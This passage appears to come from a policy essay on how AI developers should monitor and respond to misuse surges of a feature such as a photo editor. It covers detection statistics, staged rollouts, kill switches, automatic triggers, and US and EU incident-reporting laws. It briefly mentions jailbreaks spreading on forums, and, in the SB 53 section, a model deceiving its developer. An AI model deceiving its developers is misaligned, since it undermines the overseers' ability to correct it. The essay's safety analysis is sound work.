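For the permanent decision, the company has to weigh the harm that would remain with the best available safeguards against the editor's full value, not just the value of a few days of use. Ziosi and colleagues explain that safety engineers in other industries often divide risks into three bands: those they reject outright, those they accept as low enough, and those in between, which they reduce as far as is reasonably practicable. The company could set these bands for the photo editor before the launch, when it has less money and pride invested in keeping the feature.

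After each fix, the company should measure misuse again before deciding whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If the risk is still too high, it can add more safeguards, or halt or recall the feature. If it reopens the editor, it should do so in stages, because the people who found the first weakness will probably look for another.

### Severe and rare misuse

Waiting for a statistical surge makes no sense for misuse that could kill many people. The photo editor is unlikely to help anyone make a biological weapon or disable a hospital's computers, but the assistant it is part of might. A pause is justified if it has more than a 0.01% chance of preventing harm 10,000 times as great as the harm the pause would cause.

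A single flag from a classifier may not reach even that level. Suppose 1 request in 10 million seriously seeks help with a weapon, and the classifier is as accurate as in the earlier example, catching 90% of misuse and wrongly flagging 0.1% of other requests. It would flag about 10,000 innocent requests for every real one, so each flag would have about a 0.009% chance of being right. If the company paused the assistant after every flag, the assistant would never run. The company can instead block each flagged request automatically, which would affect only about 0.1% of legitimate requests, and have a specialist review the most serious ones.

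A single case of misuse can justify restricting a feature if a specialist has confirmed it. If the assistant refused the request, the company should act against the account and may not need to change the feature. If the assistant gave substantial help, staff should try the same request themselves. If it works again, anyone else who finds the wording can get the same help, and the company has good reason to restrict the feature immediately. Staff should also search the logs for similar requests, because earlier cases may have gone unnoticed.

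Williams and Scurrell propose a similar principle for outside monitoring, in which one severe incident would prompt escalation but many mild ones would not. That is sensible for weapons, but a company also needs a trigger for large numbers of mild incidents. Otherwise it could ignore thousands of doctored pictures because none was catastrophic. Williams and Scurrell also want regulators to add up minor signals.

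Finding no cases is weak evidence that severe misuse isn't happening. If reviewers find none in a million requests, they can rule out only rates above about 3 per million, at 95% confidence. At a true rate of 3 per million, they would still have a 5% chance of finding none (e^−3). For an assistant with a million requests a day, 3 per million could mean more than 1,000 cases a year. To rule out a rate of more than one case a year, the company would need about three years without a case. These figures assume that reviewers recognize every case. If they miss half, the limit doubles to about 6 per million.

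### Making fast action possible

Pausing or rolling back a feature is much less useful if engineers need a day to do it, as OpenAI's did with GPT-4o. Most of what makes a rollback fast has to be in place before the launch.

A staged rollout, like the canary tests described earlier, starts with a small random share of users and expands if nothing goes wrong. Ziosi and colleagues list gradual release among the strategies that developers can match to the level of risk. Each stage has to include enough users and last long enough to reveal the problem. Suppose a random 10% of users get the photo editor. Reviewers would expect to find 0.2 sexual images of real people a day from this group, or 0.6 if the editor tripled the rate. A single test with a false alarm risk below 5% would detect the tripling only 41% of the time after one week, and 73% of the time after two weeks.

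The small stage would still limit the damage, because it would produce a tenth as many victims as a full launch. It is less useful against jailbreaks that spread through forums, since people may not bother to look for a jailbreak until millions can use the feature. So the company shouldn't treat low misuse in the first stage as proof that misuse will stay low after the full launch.

After the full launch, the company can keep measuring the editor's effect by withholding it from a random share of users for a few months and comparing their misuse with everyone else's. Suppose misuse would triple from 100 to 300 cases a day if everyone had the editor. A held-back tenth of users would then produce 10 of 280 daily cases, instead of the 28 expected if the editor had no effect, and the difference would be obvious within a day.

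Withholding the editor from a tenth of users is not enough to detect its effect on rarer misuse. Even if the editor had no effect, there would be a 23% chance (0.9^14) that all 14 sexual images came from users who had it. Withholding it from half of users would reduce that chance to about 1 in 16,000. But few companies would keep a popular feature from half their customers for long, and some of those customers would borrow a friend's account.

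Engineers also need feature switches, settings that the service checks on each request and that staff can change within minutes without releasing new software. Separate switches for pictures of people, new accounts and individual countries would make the narrower restrictions possible, whereas a single switch for the whole editor would only let the company leave everything on or turn everything off.

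The switches used to restrict or turn off a feature have to cover every route to it, including the website, the phone apps and any outside products built on the same model. For example, X's edit button remained available to non-paying users after the restrictions on Grok.

The company needs to rehearse a rollback, because the earlier version may no longer run properly. The company might have deleted it, changed the format of users' files, or reassigned its servers to the new version. The old version may also lack a safeguard that engineers have added since, so restoring it could bring back a weakness they had fixed. A practice run with a small share of users would reveal most of these problems. A rollback also doesn't remove pictures that people have made, so the company needs a separate way to disable shared links and delete stored copies.

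One named person should have the authority to pause the feature without approval, with a deputy for nights and holidays. A pause that needs approval from an executive who has promised the feature to investors will probably come late.

### Automatic triggers or human judgment

A company could also let software restrict the feature as soon as an alarm goes off. The main advantage is speed. If an alarm went off at 6 p.m. on Friday and nobody made a decision until 9 a.m. on Monday, the photo editor's surge would produce about ten more victims. An on-call manager could prevent that delay but would still be under commercial pressure. Williams and Scurrell argue that companies have a commercial incentive to deploy their products and therefore design their tests to confirm that a product is ready. The same incentive could lead a manager to put off a decision by repeatedly asking for another day of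 data.

The strongest argument for human judgment is the number of false alarms. If a company monitored 1,000 pairs of features and harms, each with a CUSUM chart that gave one false alarm a year, it would get nearly three false alarms a day. If every alarm triggered an automatic shutdown, parts of the assistant would constantly go on and off. This would disrupt legitimate users, and staff would soon look for ways to disable the triggers.

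This is a good reason to limit automatic triggers to a handful of serious harms, but a weaker reason to rule out automatic action altogether, because software can apply a filter for a few hours and leave longer measures to a person. A false alarm would then cause far less disruption than a three-day pause.

Manipulation is harder to prevent. In the earlier example, the company expected 6 ordinary cases over three days, and the alarm went off at 14. Eight people with one account each could therefore add the other eight cases and shut down the editor, perhaps to hurt a competitor. The company can make this more difficult by counting only requests that the editor carried out. The eight people would then have to get past the safeguards, and if they can, a restriction may be right whatever their motives. Complaints that staff can't trace to a request shouldn't trigger anything automatically, because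 anyone can send hundreds of them.

Staff can also manipulate a trigger by raising the expected count, narrowing the definition of misuse or delaying reviews until the launch period ends. This is harder to hide if the company sets the definitions before launch and records every later change. The company should still change a bad trigger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends that policymakers update their own thresholds over time and replace the underlying measure if necessary. A company could do the same between launches, when no particular feature is at stake.

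A reasonable compromise is for software to impose a limited restriction for the most serious harms, after which the named person has a few hours to extend, change or lift it. Anyone who lifts it should have to write down why. If nobody decides in time, the restriction should stay for severe harms and lapse for mild ones. Commercial pressure can still influence the decision, but someone must then take responsibility for keeping the feature fully available.

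### What developers' safety frameworks cover

Several large AI developers have published safety frameworks that describe when they would stop or restrict a model. According to Ziosi and colleagues, these frameworks generally use capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. Some developers, such as Meta, treat a threshold as a tripwire for withholding a model from release or stopping its development. Others, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, use a series of thresholds that require increasingly strict safeguards.

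Such capability thresholds are a poor fit for ordinary misuse surges. The companies tend to focus on the same few dangers, including chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A capability test also can't measure how many people exploit a photo editor's ability to alter clothing, and that number changes in a surge while the ability stays the same.

Ziosi and colleagues also find that the frameworks often lack a safety margin, an allowance for the possibility that tests understate a danger or that people will get around the safeguards. A limit on misuse needs a margin for similar reasons. If the company wants to tolerate no more than 15 cases per 10,000 requests, but its sample catches only two thirds of them, it should act when the measured rate reaches 10 per 10,000.

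In aviation, the American regulator sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. AI developers mostly set their own limits, which makes them hard for outsiders to compare.

### State laws on catastrophic incidents

California and New York require developers of the most powerful models to report "critical safety incidents", but the definition excludes nearly all misuse surges. California's SB 53 covers four kinds of incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). Two involve death or injury after someone steals or alters a model or its developer loses control of it. The third is a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The fourth is harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

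Thousands of sexual images would not meet this definition, and some severe misuse might not either. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so an attack that a hacker directs step by step may not count. A developer also does not seem to have to report that its model helped someone plan a biological weapon if the plan failed and nobody was hurt.

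Developers in California have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition of an incident but gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days (New York State Senate). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Penalties can reach $1 million per violation in California (Wharton, *Developments in Accountable AI*) and $3 million for repeat violations in New York.

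Neither law sets a level of misuse at which a company must withdraw a feature. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required a way to shut models down, but the governor vetoed it. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that SB 53 has no such requirement.

The laws could still make some voluntary triggers binding. Both states require large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and both can penalize a company that doesn't follow its own. If a company promised in its framework to withdraw a feature after one confirmed case of biological misuse, that promise would probably be enforceable. The risk of penalties also gives companies a reason to keep their promises vague.

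The public will learn little from the reports about how often companies catch problems themselves, because both states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymized summaries, California from 2027 and New York from 2028.

### European rules

The European Union's AI Act imposes a wider range of duties, but most depend on the type of system. Article 73 requires companies to report serious incidents involving high-risk systems, as the European Commission (2025) explains in draft guidelines. High-risk uses include hiring and medical devices, so a consumer photo editor would not normally be covered.

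A separate, voluntary code of practice covers general-purpose models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Companies that sign it must watch for serious incidents in media reports and other outside sources, and give users and third parties a way to report them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). They then have 2 to 15 days to notify the authorities, depending on severity. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) gives the limit as 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for serious harm to health or violations of fundamental rights.

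If the editor runs on one of these models, a surge of sexual images might count as a violation of fundamental rights. That would make the code broader than the American state laws, but 15 days is slow for a feature that can harm thousands of victims in an afternoon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission has also been able to order the recall of a general-purpose model since August 2, 2026.

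The European rule closest to a duty to respond to ordinary misuse is the ban on AI tools for undressing people, which applies from December 2, 2026. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that, besides tools built for that purpose, the ban covers a provider whose system can foreseeably and repeatably produce such images, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent them and to correct reported misuse.

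A jailbreak of the photo editor that thousands of people are copying would be strong evidence that the result is foreseeable and repeatable. The company would then need to show that its safeguards were reasonable and that it acted on reports. Records of its alarms, filters and rollbacks could help it show both. But the ban sets no misuse rate or deadline for acting. It also covers fewer kinds of image than the counts of Grok's images did. The European Parliament's *AI Act* summary refers to intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, so many pictures of people in bikinis may remain legal under the ban.

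### The American 48-hour rule

The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) sets a much shorter deadline, but for individual images. Online platforms must remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. The rule covers realistic AI-made images as well as real ones. The FTC's *TAKE IT DOWN Act enforcement starts now* (2026) warns of penalties of $53,088 per violation. Before enforcement began on May 19, 2026, the agency's chairman sent reminders to 15 companies, including X (FTC, 2026).

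The removal duty applies to images published on a platform, and mainly to services whose primary purpose is to host users' content. It clearly matters to a social network with a built-in image generator. A private assistant that returns a picture only to the person who asked for it may fall outside the rule, but Digital Watch's *FTC targets nudify tools over TAKE IT DOWN Act compliance* reports that the FTC has also sent warning letters to AI "nudify" tools.

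A platform can meet every removal deadline while the tool that makes the images stays available. If the photo editor's company also ran a social network, it could remove each picture within 48 hours while users made hundreds more. It could at least add the number of removal requests to the counts it monitors. Each removal request comes from the person in the picture or a representative and must include enough information to locate the image, so staff could often trace the image to an editing request in the editor's logs.
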